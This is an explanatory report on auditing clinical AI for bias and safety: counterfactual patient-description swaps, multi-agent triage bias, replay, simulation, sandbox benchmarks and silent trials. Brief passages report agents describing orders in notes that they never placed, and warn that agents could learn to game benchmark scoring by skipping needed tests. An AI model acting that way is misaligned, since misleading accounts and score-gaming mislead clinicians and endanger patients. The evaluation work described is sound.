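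### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, many of them with methods designed to close gaps between groups. On that data, the methods reduced those gaps without much loss of overall accuracy, though closing the gap in error rates tended to widen the gap in calibration, consistent with the theorem. Overall accuracy carried over well to data from other hospitals, but fairness did not. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

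Thresholds may explain part of this. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) took models trained on data from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them on Stanford's images. One model still distinguished patients with fluid in the lungs from those without it well, with an AUC above 0.82, but its sensitivity at the old threshold fell from 42% to under 1%. If group differences arise mainly at the threshold, and thresholds transfer this poorly, a fairness result from one hospital is weak evidence about another.

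Some gaps between patient groups recur across studies. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested one model on three datasets and found the worst results for patients under 40 in all of them. Its main score, F1, falls when disease is rarer, so lower prevalence in young people could explain some of the gap. But Lotfinia and colleagues also found age differences in AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, in 64 of their 117 models. A hospital buying an X-ray system should probably check performance by age as carefully as by race.

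Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create a performance gap between groups that doesn't exist within any one hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all patients, AUC differed significantly by race for 40 of the 117 models. Most of the Black patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison of hospitals.

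### How many patients are enough?

The ward comparison was based on only 50 deteriorating patients. In the first group, 36 of 40 were caught (95% confidence interval 77% to 96%), and in the second, 4 of 10 were caught (17% to 69%). These intervals use Wilson's method, a standard method for small samples. The gap between the groups is very likely real, but it could be anywhere from about 18 to 74 percentage points.

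For larger samples, the margin of error on a sensitivity s is roughly:

1.96 × √[s × (1 − s) ÷ n]

Here n counts only the ill patients in the group. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, the hospital needs 246 of them. If 5% of patients deteriorate, it needs about 4,900 patients from the group, and if the group makes up a tenth of the ward's patients, it needs about 49,000 patients altogether. Few hospitals could do this alone for every group they care about.

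Two breast screening studies from 2026 show this limit. Both found no notable differences between groups in how AI compared with human readers, which is some evidence against large gaps. But in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* required the AI to be no more than 5 points worse than the first human reader. In one deprivation band, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points better than the reader's, but it failed this requirement because the interval around that difference ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better.

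Small samples can also produce false alarms about bias. The measured difference between the best and worst group is always above zero, even when a system treats everyone equally. At the Boston hospital, the typical gap in AUC between racial groups was 0.060, and Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce about 0.046. Repeat images of the same patient make the problem worse because they aren't independent. When the researchers shuffled the race labels at random and counted every image as independent, 52% of the tests of false-positive rates found a statistically significant difference. When they used patients as the unit of analysis instead, 5% did, as expected by chance.

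### Missing records and combined groups

An auditor can compare only the groups recorded in the data. Two of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used include race, and both are from the United States. In the second-reader study, one of the lowest results for AI was among women whose ethnicity was "not specified". Sensitivity for this group was 6 points lower with AI than with human readers, though the interval just included zero. The label gives no information about who these women are or what they have in common.

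Errors in patients' recorded group tend to make performance gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose a system detects 90% of ill patients in one group and 60% in another, but a fifth of the ill patients recorded in the second group belong to the first. The second group's measured sensitivity will be 66% instead of 60%.

Patient attributes also overlap. Lotfinia and colleagues found differences by type of insurance, but most were no longer significant when they compared patients of similar age. (Medicare mainly covers older people.) In other cases, looking at two attributes together reveals more than looking at either alone. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more missed disease among Hispanic women than among white women. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women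 over 80. But two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups and three types of insurance already make 96 groups, most with too few patients to measure performance.

Alternatively, software can search for groups in which a model does badly, whether or not they match any recorded category. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that groups found this way had significantly larger performance gaps than the usual demographic groups. Some of this difference is expected, because a search for the worst groups will turn up a few in which the model did badly by chance. The hospital should confirm any gap found this way on new patients before acting on it.

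### No trustworthy outcome

The hardest problem is that the labels used to measure performance can themselves be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could solve this because they had a second outcome to check against, but often there isn't one. The labels in the big X-ray datasets mostly come from software that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists miss disease more often in one group, more of that group's sick patients will be labeled healthy.

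Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors recorded it in 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. Measured against those records, a model that copies the doctors perfectly will score 100% sensitivity in both groups, but its true sensitivity is 90% in the first and 60% in the second. None of the four measures can detect this gap. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) likewise argues that neither calibration nor equalised odds stops a model from preserving a bias already in the outcome.

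An auditor can look for evidence that depends less on the original clinician's judgement, such as laboratory values, later diagnoses or a fresh reading by specialists who don't know the patient's group. This evidence still has gaps, because biopsy results exist only for patients whose doctors chose to do a biopsy, and later diagnoses exist only for patients who came back.

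## What does changing only the patient's description reveal?

In a counterfactual swap, an auditor runs the same case through a system twice, changing only one patient attribute, and checks whether the advice changes. The test doesn't require knowing the correct advice, so it works even when the recorded outcomes can't be trusted. Economists had already tested employers this way. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out matching job applications under different names.

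### How a swap works

1. Fix the case. The auditor picks cases in which the attribute shouldn't affect the right answer, so a test that swaps men for women leaves out pregnancy and prostate cancer.
2. Change one attribute and nothing else. "A 47-year-old white man with a fever" becomes "a 47-year-old Black man with a fever". A version that doesn't mention race helps to show which label moved the answer.
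3. Run every version several times.
4. Compare the versions case by case.

Changing only one attribute is hard because a first name suggests both gender and race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, therefore uses several swaps. The main one changes the patient's gender and name together. Another keeps the name and changes only the stated gender, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". A third only replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. If that changes the answers as often as the gender swaps do, gender probably isn't the reason.

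Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 emergency cases, each in a Black and a white version, and asks for a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The two versions get the same level in 92 cases. The Black version is one level more urgent in 6 cases and the white version in 2. Three measures describe this result:

- The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changed, here 8%.
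- The direction of the flips is 6 to 2.
- The mean gap is the average difference between the versions, here (6 − 2) ÷ 100, or 0.04 of a level.

### Running the same version again

Some answers would change even without a swap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical agent chose different actions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care decisions and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, overall rates ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The 8% flip rate in the example could therefore be due entirely to random variation between runs.

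As with automated attacks, the control is to rerun the unchanged text and use the flip rate between those runs as the baseline. This is necessary even when the model's randomness setting is zero, because its answers can still vary.

*Instability Floors* (2026) shows that comparing flip rates has its own weakness, because it can understate how differently a model treats two versions of a patient. Suppose a model recommends emergency care in 90% of runs for the first version and 80% for the second. Two runs of the first version will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and two runs of the second will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the average floor is 25%. A run of the first version will differ from a run of the second 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The flip rate is only one percentage point above the floor, even though the model recommends emergency care 10 percentage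 points less often for the second version.

In general, the flip rate exceeds the floor by the square of the difference in probability, here 0.1², or 0.01. A flip rate at the floor is therefore no evidence that the attribute has no effect. The comparison is more misleading if the auditor reruns only one version. If that is the 80% version, the floor is 32%, so the swap seems to make the model more consistent.

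The direction of the flips is more informative, because random flips should go either way about equally often and so tend to cancel out in the mean gap. To claim there is no effect, an auditor still has to test enough cases to rule out any gap that would matter.

A stricter control makes a harmless edit, such as rephrasing the case, instead of changing the patient's identity. *Compared to What?* (2026) used this control on 919 MedQA cases and found that changing the patient's gender flipped answers about as often as rephrasing did (14.9% and 14.1%). It also repeated an earlier experiment on race, in which harmless edits produced effects matching four of the five significant ones. Some identity changes did have larger effects than harmless edits. DAS red-teaming found a 24% flip rate after identity changes but had no such control.

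### 32 descriptions of each patient

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai published one of the largest clinical studies of this kind in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The questions covered triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

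*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as rich, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as poor. According to the review, these patterns held across all nine models and after correction for testing many hypotheses at once, so they are unlikely to be noise.

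Newer models don't necessarily do better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases with the same 32 labels and an unlabelled control. GPT-5, which is now also out of date, was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures.

A 2026 preprint, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, tested OpenEvidence on the same questions, using 100 cases and 20 labels. OpenEvidence's answers on triage, tests and treatment were consistent across labels, but its answers on mental health screening differed sharply. Perhaps guidelines determine most of the other decisions, while screening leaves more room for a label to influence the answer.

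### Typing errors and dramatic language

Patients also differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. Typing errors and extra spaces imitated people with limited English or little experience of computers, and uncertain wording imitated people with health anxiety. The MIT team used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a lab test.

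The table gives some of the results for the question about managing at home, averaged over the models and both sets of messages. Each figure is the difference from the result for the original messages, in percent.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Care reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
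| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice only slightly more often than typing errors did, but it reduced care about five times as much. Counting only how often the advice changed would not have revealed this difference. But a language model rewrote the messages to create the gender and tone versions, so it may have changed other words as well.

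MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. The table suggests a smaller effect, because some of the changes seem to have gone the other way. More worrying, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men when the same extra spaces were added to everyone's messages.

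These changes may affect doctors less than models. MIT News reports that the same kinds of change didn't affect clinicians' accuracy in follow-up work. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models were more sensitive than clinicians to changes of gender and style, but clinicians were more sensitive to changes of format, which can hide or play down medical details.

### Frequent visitors and psychiatric histories

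Unlike most swap studies, one by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center, published in npj Digital Medicine in October 2026, included what later happened to the patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the team took emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose which patient to prioritise, and with neutral records all three chose the right one well above chance.

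The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and hospital, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label did some harm in every combination of model and hospital, whereas race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

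Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the wordings weren't always medically equivalent. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which a doctor should respond to differently. Still, moving the second patient down the queue is hard to defend, because someone who injected heroin today is probably at higher risk of an overdose or a serious infection.

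### *Disparity Laundering*

All these tests involve a single model. Developers are also building systems in which several agents discuss a case before deciding, partly because they hope the group will average out its members' mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether a group also averages out bias.

They wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency cases, each in five versions: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and no stated race. They used five open models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama). For each test, five copies of one model answered independently, discussed the case for two rounds, and passed their answers to a final step that made the decision. The researchers arranged the agents in four ways:

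- In the shared pool, every agent saw the answers of the other four.
- In the ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' answers.
- In the chain, each agent saw only the answer of the agent before it.
- In the hub, one agent saw everyone's answers and the others saw only that agent's.

The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement three times, which gave each combination 360 comparisons between the Black and white versions.

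The patient's label affected the agents' answers before any discussion began. Each reading in the table below is the median of the five agents' independent answers to one case in one run, and each model has 1,440 readings. The last column shows flips in one direction minus flips in the other.

| Model | Readings that flipped | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Net shift towards urgent care for the Black version |
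|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 7.0% |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 2.6% |

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the level changes when the same version is rerun, and some of these flips must be noise. In one published case, the version with a white patient got level 4, then 3, then 4 in three runs. But noise should produce about as many flips in each direction, and the split here was 99 to 11.

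Discussion didn't remove the gap. In all 20 combinations, the final decisions were on average more urgent for Black patients, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. The gap was larger after discussion than before it in 12 combinations, smaller in 7 and unchanged in one. Wang and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is reliably safe, which seems right. The data are too noisy to rank the arrangements, since the gap for MedGemma in the ring ranged from 0.025 to 0.083 over three runs. The 20 combinations also all use the same 120 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 separate studies.

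One case that explains the title involved a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a procedure. All five Qwen3 agents chose level 3 when he was described as white. When he was described as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. Both final decisions were unanimous and looked reasonable, so a reviewer who saw only one version would have had no reason to object.

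Reading the agents' reasoning wouldn't have helped detect the differences. When the researchers had Qwen3 and Mistral explain their reasoning, the final decisions differed between versions of the patient's description in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

### Repairs that failed and one that worked

Instructing the final step to ignore race changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level and did not consistently reduce it. Removing race from the text that the final step read did not consistently reduce the gap either, because the agents' answers already reflected race. Warning every agent about stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of 20 combinations, and Phi-4's average gap grew from 0.033 to 0.078.

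The proposed repair gives each of the five agents a different version of the patient. In the shared pool, the gap between the agents given the Black and white versions of the patient shrank by 67% to 94% by the end of the discussion. In the chain, where the five views never fully mix, the gap grew in three models and persisted in the other two. These percentages compare a gap between two agents with the original gap between two final decisions. They aren't a direct before-and-after measure, because the repaired system makes only one decision per patient.

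A simpler fix, giving all five agents the version with no stated race, worked at least as well in this test. It makes the gap zero by definition, and accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues argue that their more elaborate method would still be useful when a record hints at race through other details. That's plausible, but they tested only explicit labels.

### How much difference does it make?

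A mean gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, one patient in 20 moves by one triage level. With the gaps in this study, if 100 emergency patients were described as Black instead of white, about 2 to 7 more would move up a level than down.

On the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, single agents matched it only 35% to 44% of the time. They missed by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, at least ten times the racial gap. For any one patient, poor triage is therefore a bigger danger than the racial label. But a small shift that always goes the same way can still add up over thousands of patients, whereas random errors are spread across everyone.

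The mean gap also gives every one-level change the same weight, although moving from 3 to 2 can get a patient a bed immediately instead of after an hour in the waiting room, and moving from 5 to 4 may change little. The rates of the UT Southwestern flips understate their seriousness, because each flip put a patient who was about to deteriorate behind one who wasn't.

### Which answer was right?

Swapping the patient's description can show that a label changed the answer, but not which answer was better. If the man with the fever needed level 2, the system gave the white patient too low a priority, and if he needed level 3, it used a bed unnecessarily for the Black patient.

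As a partial solution, *Instability Floors* proposes counting separately the flips in which clinicians would accept both answers. Those flips show sensitivity to the label without a clinical error. In the remaining flips, at least one version of the patient got bad advice. Jarrett and colleagues' use of later deterioration is stronger evidence, although a real patient's outcome can become less relevant when a detail is added to the description. For example, the patient who deteriorated may never have been the frequent visitor described in the altered version.

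Some attributes should change the advice. A 70-year-old with chest pain is at higher risk than a 20-year-old. A doctor might reasonably admit a patient with pneumonia because they have no home to recover in, so part of the shift that Omar and colleagues found for homeless patients may be appropriate. But according to the review of their work, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. Mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients are harder to justify, because the group's higher rate of depression is a poor reason to assess someone who came in with a sprained ankle.

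### One label, many differences

The records of real patients from two groups usually differ in more than the patient's description. They may also differ in language, insurance, past tests and the tone of the notes. Changing only the description holds these constant, which makes the cause of any change in the output clear but misses much of the bias that enters through the rest of the record. The null result for race in ChatGPT Health, for example, applies only to records that are otherwise identical.

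The stigma study shows how a model could treat one group worse even if swapping patients' race never changed its answers. Suppose staff describe 20% of one group and 10% of another as frequent visitors, and the description moves a high-risk patient down the queue 9% of the time. The model would then wrongly demote 1.8% of high-risk patients in the first group and 0.9% in the second. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal this difference but couldn't show that the notes caused it, so a hospital needs both that comparison and tests that change only the description.

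### Can more care be a harm?

Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent triage for Black patients is a harm, because care should depend on need, not identity. Emergency departments have limited beds, so moving one patient up makes another wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions can also injure the patient who receives them.

In the same study, most of the models under-triaged more often than they over-triaged, so rating Black patients as more urgent could bring some of them closer to the right level. In four of the five models, the error was smaller when the patient was described as Black. The differences were tiny, at most 0.034 of a level, and the recorded triage levels may themselves be biased.

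The shift is a crude way to correct for the under-treatment of Black patients elsewhere in medicine, because a racial label doesn't reliably identify who needs more care. It rates some Black patients as more urgent than they are and does nothing for white patients whom the model has under-triaged. If a hospital finds that the more urgent answer is usually right, it should get the system to give that answer for both versions of the patient's description.

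## How can a workflow be reproduced before patients are exposed?

Changing a patient's description tests one answer at a time. A hospital can also rehearse the work around a system before its output reaches anyone, by replaying past cases, using simulated patients and staff, letting agents work in a copy of the health record, or running the system on live data with its output hidden. These methods are listed from least to most realistic, and the more realistic ones are usually more expensive.

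### Replaying past patients

In a replay, the hospital runs the system on past records as if each stay were happening again. When the replay reaches noon on Monday, the software gets only what was in the record by then. A replay can cover thousands of patients cheaply and can expose poor accuracy, gaps between patient groups and an unmanageable number of alerts.

A common mistake when replaying past cases is to give the model data that wasn't yet available at the time of the prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a patient admitted with unexplained abdominal pain who turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Hospitals finalise billing codes only after discharge, so a model given all the codes can "predict" the death from the code for cardiac arrest. Each item therefore needs a record of when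 staff could first have seen it, but *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that diagnosis codes usually lack one.

Clinicians' own actions can leak too, as the antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model. Testers can check for this by discarding every prediction made after clinicians began to act. When Wong and colleagues did so for the second version, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four sites. The result depends on which action counts as the start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUC of 0.75 under one definition of sepsis when only predictions before the first lactate test counted. (Doctors often order that test because they suspect sepsis.)

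Timing can change how well a system appears to perform. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* replayed the model's first version on 145,885 emergency visits. The model raised an alert at some point in about 41% of visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity was 14.7% within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

A replay should also copy the hospital's alert rules. Muting repeat alerts is common and saves work, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the second version's AUC for individual predictions fell from an already low 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

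Past records don't show what would have happened if patients had been treated differently. If a nurse gave fluids early and the patient recovered, an alert for that patient looks like a false alarm, even if the patient needed the fluids. If the system recommends a drug that the doctor didn't give, nobody knows what it would have done.

*AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made one way to estimate the results of making them another way. Suppose the system would have sent 100 similar patients to intensive care, and doctors sent 20 of them. The simplest method counts each of those 20 five times, so that they stand in for all 100. This works only if the 20 resemble the other 80 in everything that affects the outcome. If doctors picked the patients who looked sickest, and the records don't show this, intensive care will seem more dangerous than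 it is. If doctors never made the choice that the system recommends, the records contain no patients from which to estimate its results.

### NOHARM: replaying requests to specialists

Language models can be tested on questions that primary care doctors once sent to specialists. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases across ten specialties from 4,356 such electronic consultations at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. They also made ten variants of each case that shouldn't alter the advice, for a total of 1,100 cases. The severe-error rates that Palmer reported for specialised and general tools come from this study.

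Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and the team condensed the suggestions into 4,249 actions. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. A system makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

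The July 2026 version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following the weakest model's advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for recommending nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. If that share holds for the weakest model, it missed an essential action in roughly half of the cases that required one.

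No patient followed this advice, so these are rates of potential harm. They may overstate the potential harm in ordinary use, because the LLM judge often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange unprompted. But specialists had added missing details to some cases, which left the systems less to work out than they would have in a clinic, so the rates could also be too low. All the models did worse on the variants, even though the right advice was the same.

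Wu and colleagues also typed some cases into the products by hand. Every product tested both ways scored lower on typed cases than on cases sent through a direct software connection, although the tests took place on different dates. This gap may partly explain OpenEvidence's poor result in the NYU study. A hospital should test the version its staff will use.

### Simulated patients and staff

A past record contains answers only to the questions somebody asked. In a simulation, an actor or a language model plays the patient and provides facts when the system asks for them, so testers can see whether the system asks for details such as a baby's age or whether pain has moved.

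Diagnosing a patient through conversation can be much harder for a model than answering a question with the facts supplied. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AgentClinic, a 2024 test with simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell to as little as a tenth of its level on fixed questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that builds its simulated patients from real hospital records. The model has to interpret a doctor's indirect request, search the record and question a patient who answers vaguely. These simulated patients still follow predefined scenarios and are probably calmer and more coherent than a frightened real patient, so a hospital should compare a few simulated conversations with real ones before relying on the results.

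Real staff can also work on simulated cases. In a randomised part of the NOHARM study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the chatbot averaged fewer than two rounds of messages per case and left out many of its appropriate suggestions. If they had added all of those suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's.

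Testing the model alone would have missed this loss. But the scoring rewards complete plans, which suits chatbots better than busy doctors, and the participants had no ward duties. Only live trials can show how much of the effect remains in patient care. Simulations also can't detect faults in a hospital's data feeds, because the testers supply the data.

### Agents in a copy of the record

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a health record in which testers can let an agent place orders without affecting a patient, then inspect what it changed. *MedAgentBench* (2025) was an early example, with 300 tasks and 100 patient profiles. Most of its tasks took a single step, such as finding one blood result.

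PhysicianBench is closer to a doctor's work. Liu and colleagues at Stanford adapted 100 tasks from real specialist consultations, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them. Each task starts with a fresh copy of one patient's record. The agent searches for results and notes, decides what to do, creates orders and writes up the plan, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The benchmark has 670 checkpoints. Software checks details such as whether an order exists with the right drug and dose, while an LLM judge scores much of the reasoning and writing. The agent completes a task only if it passes all of its checkpoints.

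In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three runs. *InclusionMed* (2026), which ran newer models once each, reported higher best scores by November.

| Model | Tasks completed | Action checkpoints failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 12.5% |
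| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 26.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 19.6% |

With 100 tasks and one run, each completion rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the order of the top three means little. One run also can't show whether a model would complete the same tasks again. The all-or-nothing scoring is severe. Fable 5.1 failed 38 tasks even though it passed 608 of the 670 checkpoints (91%). Such strict scoring is reasonable for an agent working alone, since a patient who needs a scan gains little from an excellent note if the scan isn't ordered, but it is less reasonable for an assistant whose work a doctor will check.

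GPT-6 Astra outscored the same models on tests of written clinical reasoning. A hospital that chose an agent by its HealthBench Professional score could therefore pick one that is worse at doing the work.

Liu and colleagues call clinical reasoning the main bottleneck because it accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints. But 356 of the 670 checkpoints (53%) test reasoning, so it would account for about half of the failures even if every kind of step were equally hard. In the November results, actions had a higher median failure rate (17.4%) than reasoning (12.8%). When Liu's team examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, action failures usually happened because the agent wrote the right step in its note but never created the order, so a reader of the note would think the step had been done.

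Administrative agents need more improvement. *InclusionMed* also used CHI-Bench, which has 75 tasks in insurance authorisation, insurers' reviews and care coordination, and the best models completed 25% of them. CVS Health, Cigna and others are testing agents for similar jobs, though they may give their agents more help than the benchmark does.

A sandbox can reveal missing orders, wrong doses and actions on the wrong record, but not what happens to the patient afterwards or whether a colleague catches the mistake. PhysicianBench connects agents to the record through software requests, so it wouldn't detect that an agent has trouble navigating a hospital's screens.

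### Scoring the path as well as the answer

Two agents that correctly diagnose appendicitis get the same score on a test that grades only the diagnosis, even if they reach it differently. One might ask about the pain, order a blood test and request an ultrasound, while the other orders every scan available and starts a drug without checking for allergies.

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (PLOS Medicine, July 2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues argued for scoring three further things. Action appropriateness is whether each step makes sense at that point. Process safety includes checking for contraindications and avoiding unjustified invasive tests. Resource stewardship is whether the agent avoids unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

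Current tests reproduce clinical workflows only in part. PhysicianBench checks intermediate steps, but an agent could order several needless scans along with the right one and still pass a check that the right one was ordered. NOHARM penalises harmful actions, but its raters ignored cost.

Good doctors work in different orders, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose that expert panels define a range of acceptable practice instead of one correct path. That is expensive, and a range wide enough to be fair may include some sloppy work. They also warn that developers could train agents to score well without becoming more useful. If an agent loses a point for each extra test, for instance, it may learn to skip tests that patients need.

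### Running silently on live data

A silent trial adds what the other rehearsals lack: the hospital's real data feeds and today's patients. Practice varies widely. A 2026 review found a lack of clear guidance on how to run such trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A reasonable protocol would look like this:

1. Fix the software version, the alert threshold and the standard for success before starting. If the developer changes the model midway, the count starts again.
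2. Set the duration by the number of events, not the number of weeks. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 patients who deteriorate, or about 3,100 inpatients if 2% do.
3. Compare the results with the replay, with any score the hospital already uses, and with the time at which clinicians noticed the problem themselves.
4. Choose the patient groups and the largest acceptable gap in advance, and report how many ill patients each group contains.
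5. Agree when to stop. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or performance leaves predefined limits. The hospital also needs a rule for what the research team does if it sees an alert for a patient in immediate danger.

Published trials often have few events. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run of about a month in 2020 that collected 375 X-ray exams, of which 38 (10.1%) preceded a deterioration. That was half the rate in the earlier test data, so the same alert would have been right less often.

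At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a silent trial stopped a model from going forward. The model read ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. On past images, its AUC was 0.90. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model then ran on new patients from August to December 2020 without their doctors seeing its predictions. On 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. It flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

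The model performed poorly because its training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference no doctor would notice. The team had first suspected a difference in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. Converting the new files to match the training images raised the AUC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, with an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. If the hospital had put the model into clinical use straight after the first result, doctors would have received a warning about every infant.

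The subgroup check was weaker because the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity in girls and cite sensitivity above 90% in every group as support for the model's safety. But detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%, even if each kidney came from a different girl.

Smaller drops seem to be common. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 models that predict laboratory results generally had AUCs several points lower in a silent trial than on past data. Some data that had seemed available in the hospital's research database weren't available when the live models needed them. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent-trial figures. *P-WIN deployment* describes a 90-day silent run in a children's intensive care unit, during which requests for data failed intermittently and only about one alert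 in 25 was right.

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't show whether a system saves time, because nobody is using it. A silent trial also can't detect automation bias. It can only count the alerts that staff would have had to handle.

### 114 alerts and time for 30

Suppose a silent trial covers 1,000 inpatients, 20 of whom deteriorate. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the system flags 16 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980, or 114 patients in total. Staff have time to review 30 alerts. If they choose 30 at random, they will find an average of 4.2 of the patients who deteriorate (30 × 16 ÷ 114), which gives the workflow a sensitivity of about 21%, compared with 80% for the software alone.

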